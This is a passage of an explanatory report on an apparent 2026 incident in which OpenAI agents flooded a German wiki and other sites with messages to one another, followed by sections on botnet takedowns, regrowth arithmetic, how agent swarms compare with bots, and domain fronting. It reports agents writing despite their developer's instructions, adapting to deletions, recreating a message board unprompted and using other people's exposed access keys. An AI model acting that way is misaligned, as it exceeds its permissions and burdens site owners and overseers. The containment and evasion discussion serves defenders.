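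The moderator deleted the pages one by one, spending at least a few minutes on it every evening for six weeks. Over five days around the peak, the agents created about 400 pages a day and the moderator deleted about 100, so the wiki gained about 1,500 pages. Deleting those alone at the same pace would have taken another 15 days, even with no new pages. The clean-up went on for five weeks after the edits stopped and took tens of hours in all.

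Faster moderation would have helped less than one would expect from these numbers. The agents noticed the deletions and adapted, and software can create pages faster than any person can remove them by hand. Even a moderator who kept up would have been deleting messages that other agents had already read.

The moderator also had no practical way to contact whoever was running the agents. For each edit, a site owner typically has the text, the time and an internet address. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's in some of their posts, but someone deleting a hundred pages of apparent spam has little reason to read them closely, and spammers often use the names of well-known companies. The address can be traced to the company that supplies the connection, but only that company knows who its customer is, and it may not tell a stranger. Even a moderator who correctly guessed that the pages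 came from OpenAI would have had to find someone there who could match the pages to a particular run.

The addresses are also weak evidence of where the agents were running, because an address need not be anywhere near the model. According to collusion.wiki, 197 edits, about 1% of the total, came from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and DigitalOcean or through Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Neither the low share nor the variety of routes reliably shows whether the swarm was concentrated in one place or spread out. All of these agents could have been running in a single data centre while their edits arrived from several companies' networks, and agents on a thousand home computers could reach a site through one gateway. The sudden stop on 22 June is much better evidence that one organisation controlled the inference.

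The 1% shows that some agents had other routes to the wiki, so blocking the usual addresses might not have kept them out. Nobody knows how many more would have switched routes after a block. Security Arsenal, a security company, argues in a blog post about the case that lists of blocked addresses will not catch such agents, because AI companies' traffic comes from large ranges of cloud addresses that legitimate users share.

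### Eighty days without a message

OpenAI's staff apparently found the wiki easily but took a long time to write to anyone there. Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, at first told the Reuters journalists Satter and Seetharaman that he had heard nothing from the company. Reuters then showed OpenAI what it had found, and within hours an unsigned email about the incident reached him. He said the email fell "considerably short of what I expected from OpenAI."

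Reuters published that account on 9 September, 80 days after the first visit from an OpenAI-related address. Reuters could not reach the wiki's operator, so OpenAI may have written to that person earlier. If OpenAI did not, the moderator spent five weeks cleaning up after its agents when the company had already looked at what they had done.

The delay was also bad for OpenAI. The moderator noticed the posts nine days after the first successful edit, 19 days before the first known visit from OpenAI and two weeks before the surge. OpenAI may have spotted the activity internally without visiting the site, but on the public evidence a volunteer with no monitoring tools noticed it well before the developer did. A complaint that reached the right team in early June could have ended the runs before most of the posts existed, but the moderator didn't know there was anyone to complain to.

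Leitner told Reuters that responsibility lies with the people and organisations behind the agents, not with "a supposedly moral machine".

### Volunteers find more sites

Nightingale published its data with its report, and others began searching within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers who compare finds on the chat service Discord.

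Most of the reported activity was small in scale. In *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites*, Nolan (2026) reports that the agents made close to 30 edits to the chemistry wiki between May and July. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on some simple text-sharing sites, many of them about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Reuters also lists wikis about brain-teasing games, a 20-year-old hobbyist site about text-editing software, and link shorteners belonging to the University of Toronto and Vanderbilt University.

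Satter and Seetharaman write that the behaviour falls short of hacking and is in some ways closer to spam. That seems right for most of the sites, but a few findings are more troubling. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found that agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The statistics were public, and the researchers stress that nobody hacked a private FBI database, but the keys belonged to other people, and one ended up in a Vanderbilt log that anyone could read.

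Within a week of the first report, the press had printed at least five different counts of the affected sites.

| Count | Who counted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nightingale, reported by Axios | Sites added to its own report after publication |
| At least 12 | Independent researchers, reported by Nolan | Sites beyond the German wiki, as of 9 September |
| At least 14 | Swarmchasers, reported by Axios | Sites with likely agent activity, much of it unconfirmed |
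| 18 | Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, reported by Satter and Seetharaman | Previously undisclosed sites used between May and July |
| 23 | Nightingale, reported by Satter and Seetharaman | Previously unreported sites where the group found the evidence credible |

These figures are compatible because each is a minimum and people were still adding to the lists as journalists wrote. The lists overlap, so adding the rows together would count some sites more than once. Nightingale appears twice because one figure counts the sites it had written up and the other counts the finds it considered credible, whoever made them. Totals of over 30 have also appeared, more than anyone had counted by 9 September. They probably include later finds or count each wiki on a shared server as a separate site. Counting Leitner's six wikis separately instead of as one site could add five to a total.

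All the investigators who spoke to Reuters agreed that the number was above ten, but Reuters could not verify every claim. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said of the true total, "We have no idea how much is out there."

### How firm is the link to OpenAI?

The evidence for the DSE wiki is about as firm as outside evidence gets, because OpenAI has confirmed it. Axios later wrote that the company had acknowledged only the German wiki. That was the only site OpenAI had named, but its 5 September statement mentioned "several internet sites".

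Shortly after Reuters published its story, the University of Toronto said that OpenAI had contacted it about "possible activity on our site." OpenAI probably found some sign of this activity in its own records, but the statement does not confirm that it took place.

For most of the other sites, the evidence that the swarm used them is their similarity to the German wiki. Investigators looked for identical strings of text, the same or similar usernames, and work on the same obscure questions. A long identical string that appeared on two unrelated sites in the same week of June is strong evidence that the same swarm used both. Anyone could copy a string onto another site once Nightingale had put its data online, but it would have been much harder to fake an edit that a site had recorded in June. A similar username or a shared interest in Iowa is weaker evidence, but it may be the only evidence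 on a site with just a handful of posts.

Matching one site to another shows only that the same agents used both. Connecting the agents to a company requires evidence from outside the posts. An agent's statement about who made it isn't enough, because models can be wrong about this and people can write such statements as a joke. In some cases investigators traced activity to addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other customers. Axios reports that the volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

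Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reports a later allegation of scanning over three months, or roughly 180 scans a day. Even if the allegation is correct, the data hub doesn't belong in the counts of message boards, because the allegation is about scanning the site, not leaving messages on it.

OpenAI could answer most of these questions from its own logs. It told Reuters that a wider review of its agents' activity was under way and had so far found nothing as serious or as large as the Hugging Face attack. That doesn't rule out smaller incidents, and SiliconANGLE reported that the company was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways.

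### What a site owner can do

The most effective step is to stop strangers from writing. An owner can make a site read-only, require an account, or hold a newcomer's first edits until a person approves them. This would have done almost no harm to DSE wiki, because people had been editing it only about twice a year. It would do much more harm to a busy wiki, where many contributors start by fixing a small error without an account.

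Wikipedia allows automated editing but requires approval first. Early in 2026, its editors questioned and then blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist, which had been editing for weeks without permission. Gizmodo quotes a post on the agent's blog: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair." The post also included a complaint about the questioning.

That case was easier to handle than DSE wiki. TomWikiAssist used one recognisable name, and Wikipedia had a written rule and a community of editors to enforce it. The DSE moderator faced many agents that were writing even though their developer had told them not to, so a rule asking them to register first would have achieved little, though a technical limit might have worked better.

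Security Arsenal recommends watching for things people don't do, such as making very high numbers of edits day after day or saving pages without reading any. On a site as quiet as DSE wiki, even a crude alarm would have worked. Any limit on new pages that the wiki's human users could accept, say 20 a day, would have stopped the surge of 16 June within its first hours. The owner would not have needed to know whether the visitor was an agent, a spammer or an over-enthusiastic student. But such an alarm would miss agents that post only a few messages on each of many sites, which is what most of the later finds looked like.

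As a last resort, an owner can take the site down. DSE wiki was unavailable in early September, when SecurityWeek published *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, but the outage may have been caused by the sudden publicity rather than by the owner.

These measures all protect the site without stopping the swarm. The agents had tried another wiki before they succeeded on DSE wiki, and they were using several sites during the same weeks. If the moderator had locked DSE wiki on 2 June, the agents would have lost what became their busiest board and might have done somewhat worse on their questions. They would probably have kept looking for somewhere else to write.

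Keeping records does more to help everyone else. Outsiders could reconstruct the incident only because the wiki had saved most of the edits, including deleted ones, and had logged visitors' addresses publicly. The researchers also used those logs to tell when OpenAI-related addresses visited. Some of the sites kept fewer records, and a few pages are permanently lost. An owner who finds strange pages would do well to save a copy before deleting them. Publishing every visitor's address is harder to recommend because it also exposes ordinary readers, and collusion.wiki warns people about this before they click through. A private log would be nearly as useful to an investigation if the owner were willing to share it.

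An owner can also report the problem, although in June it was not obvious to whom. The hosting company is a sensible start, because it may see the same pattern on other sites. Leitner, who had six affected wikis on his servers, was better placed to notice such a pattern than any single moderator. The company that owns the visitors' IP addresses can pass a complaint on to its customer. There are also public collections of AI failures, and the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page now lists this case under the date 24 May. Such an entry helps researchers, but it does not put the owner in touch with anyone who can end a run.

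### An operator, a contact and a duty

A site owner in the moderator's position needed to know whose agents these were. Some AI companies' programs send an identifying label when they visit a site, and Security Arsenal suggests checking whether visitors with such labels are trying to edit. But the label is voluntary, and an agent that runs its own code may not send one. It would be more dependable to make the developer responsible for identifying its agents, since it can search their transcripts for the name of any site that complains. In June, a search for the wiki's name might have taken OpenAI minutes.

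Site owners' complaints can only stop the agents if they reach the developer. A developer could publish an address for these reports and assign someone who can pause a run to read them. This would be cheap compared with the monitoring that OpenAI has since built, and it would make use of people who already watch their own sites without being paid by the developer. It would also attract many mistaken and malicious reports, so the staff would need a quick way to check claims against the logs.

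OpenAI also had no clear obligation to tell the owners or the public about the wiki activity. The company had treated it as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and had a process for disclosing security incidents but not misalignment. Fortune found no law in the United States that required disclosure. In the European Union, OpenAI has signed a code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting serious harm and security breaches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either. The European Commission nevertheless confirmed to Fortune that it had received an incident report.

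According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's 31 August reply to a letter from the US Congress did not mention the wiki, even though one of the letter's questions rather clearly covered such things. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Mowshowitz calls the omission a cover-up and argues that developers should no longer be free to decide whether to disclose rogue activity.

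On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. It came with six reports on cases from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't resolve Mowshowitz's objection.

Von Arx has gone further, saying she doubts the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. This is possible but hard to establish. OpenAI's staff already had the information in June but had not decided to act on it. Publicity might have forced that decision, or OpenAI might have fixed only the web-lookup task and run the cybersecurity tests as planned.

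The case for telling the affected owner is simpler, because it doesn't depend on guessing what would have happened in July. A short, signed message to the moderator on 21 June would have explained what the pages were, asked for copies and offered help with removing them. A law would need a threshold, since few people would want a formal report each time an agent leaves one comment on a forum. Fifteen thousand edits to a site that usually gets two a year would exceed any reasonable threshold, but the 30 edits on the chemistry wiki might not, and its owner had no way of knowing that they were part of something larger.

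## What do botnet takedowns show?

The moderator of DSE wiki was trying to stop something that ran on computers the moderator couldn't reach. Police forces and security companies have had the same problem with botnets for about twenty years and have become fairly good at dealing with it. Operators lost control of most of the botnets described below within days of a takedown. Several botnets came back, though, and how soon depended at least as much on how fast somebody could rebuild them as on how much of the network the defenders had disabled.

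### How a botnet gets its orders

A botnet is a group of computers that criminals control through malware installed without the owners' knowledge. Each infected computer, called a bot, usually keeps working normally for its owner. But it also checks for orders, such as to send spam, download more malware, or join a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. A bot without orders mostly sits idle, so defenders usually try to disrupt how orders reach the bots.

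In the simplest botnets, every bot contacts a central server. The malware usually looks the server up by a domain name, such as example.com, so the operator can move to a new server without changing the malware. Defenders can seize the server, ask the company that hosts it to disconnect it, or take over the name through the registrar that sold it or the registry that keeps the master list for its ending, such as .com. Once they control the name, they can point it to a server of their own, which is called sinkholing. The bots then contact the defenders instead of the operator and get no more orders. The new server also records the addresses of infected computers, so internet providers can warn the owners. Sinkholing works less well when the operator has put the orders on a popular website that nobody wants to seize.

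In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots and passes orders along to them, so the botnet doesn't need a central server, and seizing a few machines does little. To shut it down, defenders have to work out in detail how that botnet communicates, then join it and gradually replace the entries on the bots' lists with the addresses of sinkholes, until the bots can no longer reach one another or the operator.

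Neither kind of takedown removes the malware. The owners of the infected computers can remove it if someone manages to reach them, or the police can send the bots a command that uninstalls it. The command changes files on computers whose owners haven't agreed to it, so investigators in the United States ask a court for permission first.

### Taking over the names

The standard example of cooperation against a botnet is Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers. Its later versions, which appeared in 2009, could look for commands at any of 50,000 domain names a day. The operator needed only one of these names, so defenders had to deal with all of them. According to *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013), a coalition called the Conficker Working Group analyzed the malware, worked out which names it would try, and registered them first, with help from registries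 and registrars around the world. This kept the operator from regaining control, but the group had to continue every day, at a rate of about 18 million names a year, because the computers were still infected.

One uncooperative company can undo a takedown. In 2009, defenders took over the domain names of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, but its operators bribed a registrar and got them back.

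Disconnecting a hosting company can have a large but temporary effect. When internet providers cut off McColo, which served mostly criminals, spam fell by about two-thirds, then returned to its normal level as the botnets moved to other hosts. The bots were still on the infected computers, and operators can point a domain name to a new server after losing the old one.

Nadji and colleagues also tested whether three takedowns were complete. Starting with the domain names in the court documents, they used lookup records from a large North American internet provider to find other names that had recently led to the same servers. They then picked out the names with known links to malware or a bad reputation. If a takedown had been complete, these names should have attracted little traffic.

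The 2011 takedown of Kelihos, a spam botnet, did well on this test. Lookups of the seized names stopped on the day of the takedown, and the few malware-linked names that defenders had missed soon went quiet. But in the 2012 operation against a botnet built with the Zeus malware kit, names with a bad reputation drew nearly four times as many lookups as the names in the court order. Microsoft, which led the operation, also took some names away from another group of defenders who were already sinkholing them. In the third case, also in 2012, Microsoft took control of every name ending in 3322.org and redirected those it judged malicious. Other malware-linked names on the same servers drew about 14 times as many lookups as the redirected names.

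These ratios overstate what the defenders missed, because one server may host several criminals' domain names and some innocent ones. But a gap of 14 to one is hard to explain by shared servers. Even the Kelihos botnet, whose takedown was the cleanest of the three, soon had successors. Its malware had a peer-to-peer backup that seizing the domain names did not disable.

The researchers then examined 45 botnets active at the time and judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. Nobody carried out the 42 takedowns to check this forecast. The forecast still suggests that most operators in 2013 did not use more robust designs, since central servers are much easier to build and manage.

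The largest official count of infected devices in a 2026 botnet takedown seems to come from the Netherlands. *Joint operation by police and NCSC takes down major botnet* (NCSC, 2026), published by the country's cybersecurity agency, reports at least 17 million. The botnet's 200 servers were all in the Netherlands, and each served about 85,000 devices on average. A security researcher reported the network to the agency, the police seized several servers from a hosting company for their investigation, and the company took the botnet offline. *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (NL Times, 2026) identifies it as Asocks, which sold access to its victims' internet connections. The agency mentions no attempt to clean the infected devices, and its advice to the public is about passwords and updates.

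An operation against central servers can still involve many people. On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized domains and virtual servers belonging to four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together, the botnets had infected more than three million devices, mostly equipment such as video recorders, web cameras and routers. The US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) lists 20 companies and other private organisations that helped, including cloud providers, a payment company and a games company. Canadian and German police acted against the suspected operators at the same time, which affects how fast anyone can rebuild the botnets.

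### Networks without a centre

In *SoK*, a 2013 study, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues measured all eleven peer-to-peer botnets then active and tested ways of disrupting them. Kelihos and ZeroAccess, a network that installed other malware, had weaknesses that defenders could use. Sality and the peer-to-peer version of Zeus were much harder to disrupt, and the researchers called Sality's design "extremely resilient to sinkholing."

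A botnet's long survival was poor evidence that it was hard to shut down. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived of these botnets, yet the researchers thought it would be fairly easy to sinkhole.

The study also shows that estimates of a network's size can be far off. The researchers counted both by asking bots for their lists of other bots and by placing their own machines in the network and waiting for bots to contact them. For the larger of the two Sality networks, the first method found about 22,000 internet addresses in 24 hours and the second found about 912,000, so the first method alone would have missed roughly 98% of the addresses. Counting addresses can also overstate a network's size, because a home computer's address can change during the day. In the Zeus network, the researchers found about 193,000 addresses in 24 hours but only about 140,000 distinct machines.

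That version of Zeus, better known as GameOver Zeus, stole banking passwords. Rossow and colleagues recorded up to 25,000 new infections in a day. They concluded that redirecting the bots would work only temporarily, because the malware could fall back on a changing set of domain names. They also concluded that a lasting takedown would require attacking the peer-to-peer network and getting help from several domain registries. In June 2014 the FBI and its partners did both, and the operators lost control of the network.

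Krebs on Security (2014) interviewed researchers behind the operation just afterwards. They had studied the botnet for two and a half years, during which its operators had improved it in response to earlier takeover attempts. This partly supports the common complaint, which the interviewer raised, that takedowns just teach criminals to build something better. But one of the researchers pointed out that the operators had sometimes overreacted, adding features that the defenders later used against them.

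Sality lasted until 31 August 2026, when it was 23 years old. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company worked with US and European authorities to replace the bots' lists and cut more than 15,000 infected machines off from the operator. The US Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* adds that authorities in four countries acted against domains connected with the botnet, and that the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, worked with internet providers to trace infections and warn the owners. Malware that Sality had already installed stays active until somebody removes it. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner, who co-wrote the 2013 study, called the operation the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever carried out.

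The Sality botnet, which experts had called extremely resilient, did eventually fall, but the takedown accounts for a small part of its decline. At its peak, the botnet gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to figures from the European police agency Europol reported in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). More than 98% of those machines had left the botnet before CrowdStrike acted, presumably because people had gradually cleaned or replaced their old computers.

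### Cleaning up, and coming back

Emotet spread through email, and its operators rented out access to infected computers to other criminals. It had infected more than a million computers when police from several countries took over its servers in January 2021. They used the botnet's update system to send a file that removed the malware in April. Few takedowns have been as thorough. Emotet nevertheless returned in November, about ten months after the takeover, when another botnet began installing a new version on machines it already controlled.

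The FBI used a similar method in August 2023 against Qakbot, sending infected computers a program that uninstalled the malware. According to the US Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers, and seven countries took part in the operation.

Police can also remove malware from the websites and servers that spread it. In a June 2026 operation against the SocGholish botnet, the Dutch police removed malware from infected websites and urged the owners to update their sites and change their passwords. A criminal who still has the old password can infect a cleaned website again. Worldwide, the operation cleaned 14,971 websites and took down 106 servers and domains. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November US authorities removed Gootloader, malware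 that had enabled ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, from more than 100 servers.

Malware that criminals sell as a subscription is especially hard to get rid of. Microsoft and its partners took about 2,300 domains from Lumma, which steals passwords, in May 2025, but it was active again within weeks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*, reported on 25 June 2026 that a European operation had targeted StealC, a rival product. On 12 November, Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reported that another operation under the same police campaign had also targeted StealC. Either StealC had recovered in under five months or the first operation had left part of it running. Developers have good reason to rebuild a product that has many paying customers, and those customers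 have good reason to come back.

### What police action did to DDoS-for-hire sites

The best measurements of how long a takedown lasts come from DDoS-for-hire sites, also called booters. These sites let people with little technical skill order an attack, with subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month, and some send the traffic from botnets. On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. On 5 May 2023 it seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in December.

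For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) had unusually good access because they worked with the police beforehand. The seized domains sent visitors to a page that the researchers ran, which let them see who was still trying to visit. Every Monday for two years, they also recorded the number of attacks that 207 booters advertised on their own sites. They compared these counts with three independent records of attacks, two from networks of decoy servers and one from the security company NETSCOUT. They then used a statistical model of the weekly counts to separate the effect of each wave from longer trends and seasonal changes.

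| | First wave (December 2022) | Second wave (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for at most about six weeks | No clear effect |

The sites that returned attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, even though most had very similar names. But the number of attacks recovered, so many customers must have found another supplier or method. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that such sites reported, survived both waves. Most of the growth after the first wave came from small new sites.

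Six weeks is probably an overestimate, because the number of attacks often drops around Christmas anyway. Two of the four datasets also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore treat the measured effect as an upper limit. But all four datasets show a significant drop in December 2022, so the takedown probably had some effect.

Operators can also prepare for a takedown. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examines an earlier operation, in which the FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018. Within three days, one of the sites had a new domain that ranked among the world's million most popular. Its operator had registered the name six months before the seizure, and customers' old accounts still worked.

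The first wave's clearest success was that 23 of the 48 booters never came back. One operator wrote that the income was risky and unsustainable while police were taking action, and others offered their code for sale or looked for freelance work. The second wave hit mostly people who had already decided to stay in the business, which may be why every site returned. Police also tried to reduce demand. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and had earlier spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people that DDoS attacks were illegal. While the advertisements ran, attacks on British targets stayed flat for about six months as attacks elsewhere rose. The effect disappeared shortly after the advertisements stopped.

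*Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), the researchers' own summary, describes the aim of such operations as less to shut the market down than "ensuring the market never feels stable again." That aim is sensible when teenagers are knocking each other off online games, but it would be a poor one against a swarm that could do serious damage within hours.

### The arithmetic of regrowth

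A simple calculation shows why takedowns that look overwhelming can buy so little time. Suppose a network has N machines and a takedown removes a share f of them, leaving (1 − f)N. If what remains grows at a steady rate g, then after t days it has (1 − f)N × e^(gt) machines. The network is back to its old size when this equals N, which gives

t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / g

In an example with invented numbers, a botnet doubles every 14 days, so g is ln 2 divided by 14, or about 0.05 a day. If a takedown removes half of the botnet, it regrows to its earlier size in 14 days, which is one doubling. Regrowth takes about 47 days if the takedown removes 90% and about 93 days if it removes 99%.

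| Doubling time | 50% removed | 90% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days | 47 days | 93 days |
| 28 days | 28 days | 93 days | 186 days |
| 56 days | 56 days | 186 days | 372 days |

Going from 90% to 99% delays the network's recovery by 47 more days, but it requires finding nine-tenths of the machines that the first effort missed, which are likely to be the hardest to find. Halving the growth rate after a 90% takedown adds the same delay and may be much easier. An arrest can do this by removing the person who would have rebuilt the network. Cleaning the machines does it if their owners also close the security hole that let the malware in. If machines leave the network faster than new ones join, the growth rate g is negative and the network never recovers, as seems to have happened to Sality long before its takedown.

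Real networks don't follow the formula closely, because it assumes that the surviving machines still get their orders and that growth is steady. When Mariposa's operators got their domain names back, they could regain many of their bots at once without infecting any new ones. Conficker's operators could have done the same if the working group had ever missed enough names. In the booter market, attacks stayed low for some weeks and then, in one of the datasets, rose past their old level. This looks more like new suppliers entering the market than survivors steadily multiplying. Defenders also rarely know f, as the two counts of Sality show. The formula can still help them decide, before an operation, whether to spend another month looking for the last few servers or finding the operator.

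The delay a takedown causes is also useful if somebody acts during it. Six weeks would be plenty of time for a software company to fix a flaw or for a service to replace stolen credentials.

### Are agents like bots?

AI agents differ from bots in ways that help defenders and in ways that don't.

The difference that most helps defenders is that AI agents need far more computing power than bots. A bot is a small program that can run unnoticed on a security camera, but a model as capable as those behind the July attack needs specialised chips. Whoever runs the model has to pay for the chips or steal the use of them from an owner who is likely to notice the bill. The 17 million devices in the Dutch botnet would be almost useless for running such a model. Defenders' advantage may shrink as the smaller models that run on ordinary computers improve.

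A swarm may also depend on a single supplier, as the July agents depended on OpenAI for inference. The closest botnet equivalent is a set of central servers in one country, and shutting those down still leaves the malware on victims' machines. But if many people have copies of the model's weights, defenders have to look for machines one at a time, as they do with peer-to-peer botnets.

Cutting off communications disrupts AI agents less than it disrupts bots. A sinkholed bot has nothing to do because its instructions came from outside, but an agent already has a task and can keep working on it alone.

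Agents may also replace what they lose without human help. After the first wave of takedowns, booter operators took a median of 19 hours to get a site back online. OpenAI's agents took about as long to start a new message board in July, and no operator had told them to. Some of the booters' customers had software that kept sending orders to seized sites for months, apparently because nobody noticed the sites were gone. Agents, by contrast, check whether something worked and try something else if it didn't.

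Nearly half of the booters in the first wave disappeared, and fear of arrest seems to have been part of the reason. The threat of arrest can't deter an agent, because an agent can't be imprisoned. It may deter the person who launched the agent, if there is such a person and the police can find them, but in the accidental cases of 2026 the developer was not trying to run a swarm. The closest equivalent to an arrest would be to change whatever makes the agents rebuild, such as the model's training, an impossible task or access to a shared service.

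In one respect, the 2026 swarms were far easier to contain than a botnet. Botnets grow by infecting new machines, as Sality did for years with little effort from its operator. OpenAI launched the July agents, which did not multiply in this way. In the calculation, g was zero while the tests were off, and the swarm came back because the company restarted the tests. If agents could obtain their own accounts and computing power, g would depend on how quickly they could do so, and a developer could no longer contain them just by ceasing to launch them. For now, the botnet figures are more useful as a warning about that case than as a forecast for agents that run inside one company.

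Defenders may also be able to predict what agents will do next, because copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. This would help because agents can change their methods from one hour to the next, whereas Sality's way of communicating hardly changed in 20 years, which gave researchers a fixed target. The Conficker Working Group stayed ahead of the worm by running the worm's own procedure to learn which domain names it would try. Similarly, the Nightingale researchers asked OpenAI's model where it would look for a message board, and this helped them find pages the agents had already written. Before restarting a test, a developer could try this method by running a few copies of the model under close watch to see which shared services they use first.

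## Why is it costly to block services that everyone uses?

A botnet operator who posts commands to the bots on a popular website is hard to cut off, because defenders can't seize the site without hurting its other users. People who build tools for evading internet censorship worked out the theory years ago, and Russia has since tested it nationwide.

### Hiding behind a large service

Encryption hides the contents of a web connection from whoever runs the network, but usually not the name of the site. A censor who controls the network can therefore block connections to a forbidden site. Domain fronting got around this by using the fact that companies such as Google and Amazon receive traffic for many customers' sites on the same servers. The readable part of a request named a harmless site at one of these companies, and the encrypted part named the forbidden one. The company's servers decrypted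 the request and passed it on to the forbidden site, but the censor saw only an ordinary connection to the company.

Fifield, Lan and colleagues gave the standard account in *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting* (2015), after building the technique into three anti-censorship tools, Tor, Lantern and Psiphon. They argue that a censor who cannot tell domain-fronted connections from ordinary ones must allow both or block both, and that blocking both harms things the censor values, such as trade and software updates. Any censor who hasn't switched off the internet altogether must be getting some benefit from it, and so has something to lose.

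They thought a service could still be blocked despite this, and wrote that the right question is "what it costs the censor to block it." That cost is the lowest among three options: blocking the large service, telling the traffic apart by its statistical patterns, or working outside the network, for example by physically watching people. It varies by country. China was able to block Twitter and Facebook partly because it had its own replacements. In June 2014 it blocked all of Google's services, which disrupted GoAgent, a tool that 35% of respondents in a survey of Chinese users had used in one month of 2013. It is unclear whether China was targeting such tools.

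Blocking traffic based on its statistical patterns can also cut off many ordinary connections. In a small comparison by Fifield and colleagues, six out of ten disguised connections lasted five minutes or longer, against 13% of ordinary connections from a research laboratory. Suppose one connection in a thousand is disguised and a censor cuts off every connection at five minutes. Out of 100,000 connections, the censor would cut off 60 of the 100 disguised ones and about 13,000 ordinary ones, or more than 200 ordinary connections for each disguised one.

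The protection made downloads take two to three times as long. Somebody also had to pay the large companies for the traffic. Tor's costs came to about $1,900 in April 2015, including an estimate for Microsoft's service, which Tor was getting free. Opponents could drive these costs up. In March 2015 a flood of hostile traffic ran up tens of thousands of dollars in charges for GreatFire, a group that was using cloud services to get round censorship in China.

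Domain fronting's weakness is that it depends on the company hiding the site. The large companies passed on traffic only for their own customers, so every hidden site had an account with the company that hid it. Fifield and colleagues warned that a censor could ask that company to disable domain fronting or drop the customers who used it.

### The companies in the middle

Signal, an encrypted messaging app, relied on domain fronting in Egypt, Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which all blocked direct access to it. For a year and a half, Signal's traffic went through Google, and none of the four governments was willing to block google.com. The method failed in Iran because Google refused to process requests that had got past the censors, based on how it interpreted US sanctions, according to *A letter from Amazon*, a post on Signal's blog (moxie0, 2018).

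Google stopped domain fronting for everyone in April 2018. "Domain fronting has never been a supported feature at Google," the company said in a statement quoted in CircleID's *Google Ends Domain-Fronting Feature Used by Censorship Tools* (2018), adding that it had worked only because of a quirk in its software and that a planned update had removed it. According to Signal, policy groups had lobbied Google in early 2018 to allow domain fronting from Iran, which made Google's leaders more aware of the practice and led them to discuss whether they wanted to provide cover for sites that whole countries wanted to block. Signal got 30 days' notice about a month later. Both accounts could be true, since Google could have planned the update and also welcomed the end of domain fronting.

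Signal then prepared to move to Amazon. Because Signal's software is open source, the change was public, and Amazon emailed Signal the day after noticing posts about it. Amazon threatened to suspend Signal's account immediately if it used other companies' domains as cover without permission. Within days, AWS's *Enhanced Domain Protections for Amazon CloudFront Requests* also announced a technical fix, in which Amazon would check that both parts of a connection belonged to the same customer's account. The announcement gives malware as one reason and notes that Amazon was already disabling abusive accounts.

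Other large networks took longer, though Cloudflare had begun to check for mismatched names in 2015. Microsoft announced on 26 March 2021, in *Securing our approach to domain fronting within Azure* (2021), that it would block domain fronting on its cloud. It started with new customer resources on 8 November 2022, according to *Generally available* (2022). It postponed the change for existing resources to 22 January 2024 because of customer feedback, and *Delaying Domain Front Block on Azure Front Door and CDN services* (2023) promised log entries to help customers find out whether they were affected. Microsoft therefore took nearly three years to block one technique on its own network, partly because it also had legitimate users to consider.

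Fastly, another large network, emailed the Tor Project about its plan to block domain fronting. Bocovich (2023) forwarded the email to Tor's developers in *Fastly to block domain fronting in February 2024*. Domain fronting on Fastly ended on 1 March 2024. Fifield (2024) reports in *Graphs of Snowflake bridge bandwidth since March 2024 domain fronting changes* that traffic through Snowflake, one of Tor's anti-censorship tools, then fell, but not nearly as close to zero as after a similar disruption the previous October.

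*Measuring CDNs susceptible to Domain Fronting* (2023) found domain fronting still feasible on 22 of 30 networks tested, including Fastly before its change. But Signal had needed sites so popular that a government would not dare block them. After Google and Amazon stopped allowing the technique, Signal considered it largely dead in the countries where Signal had used it.

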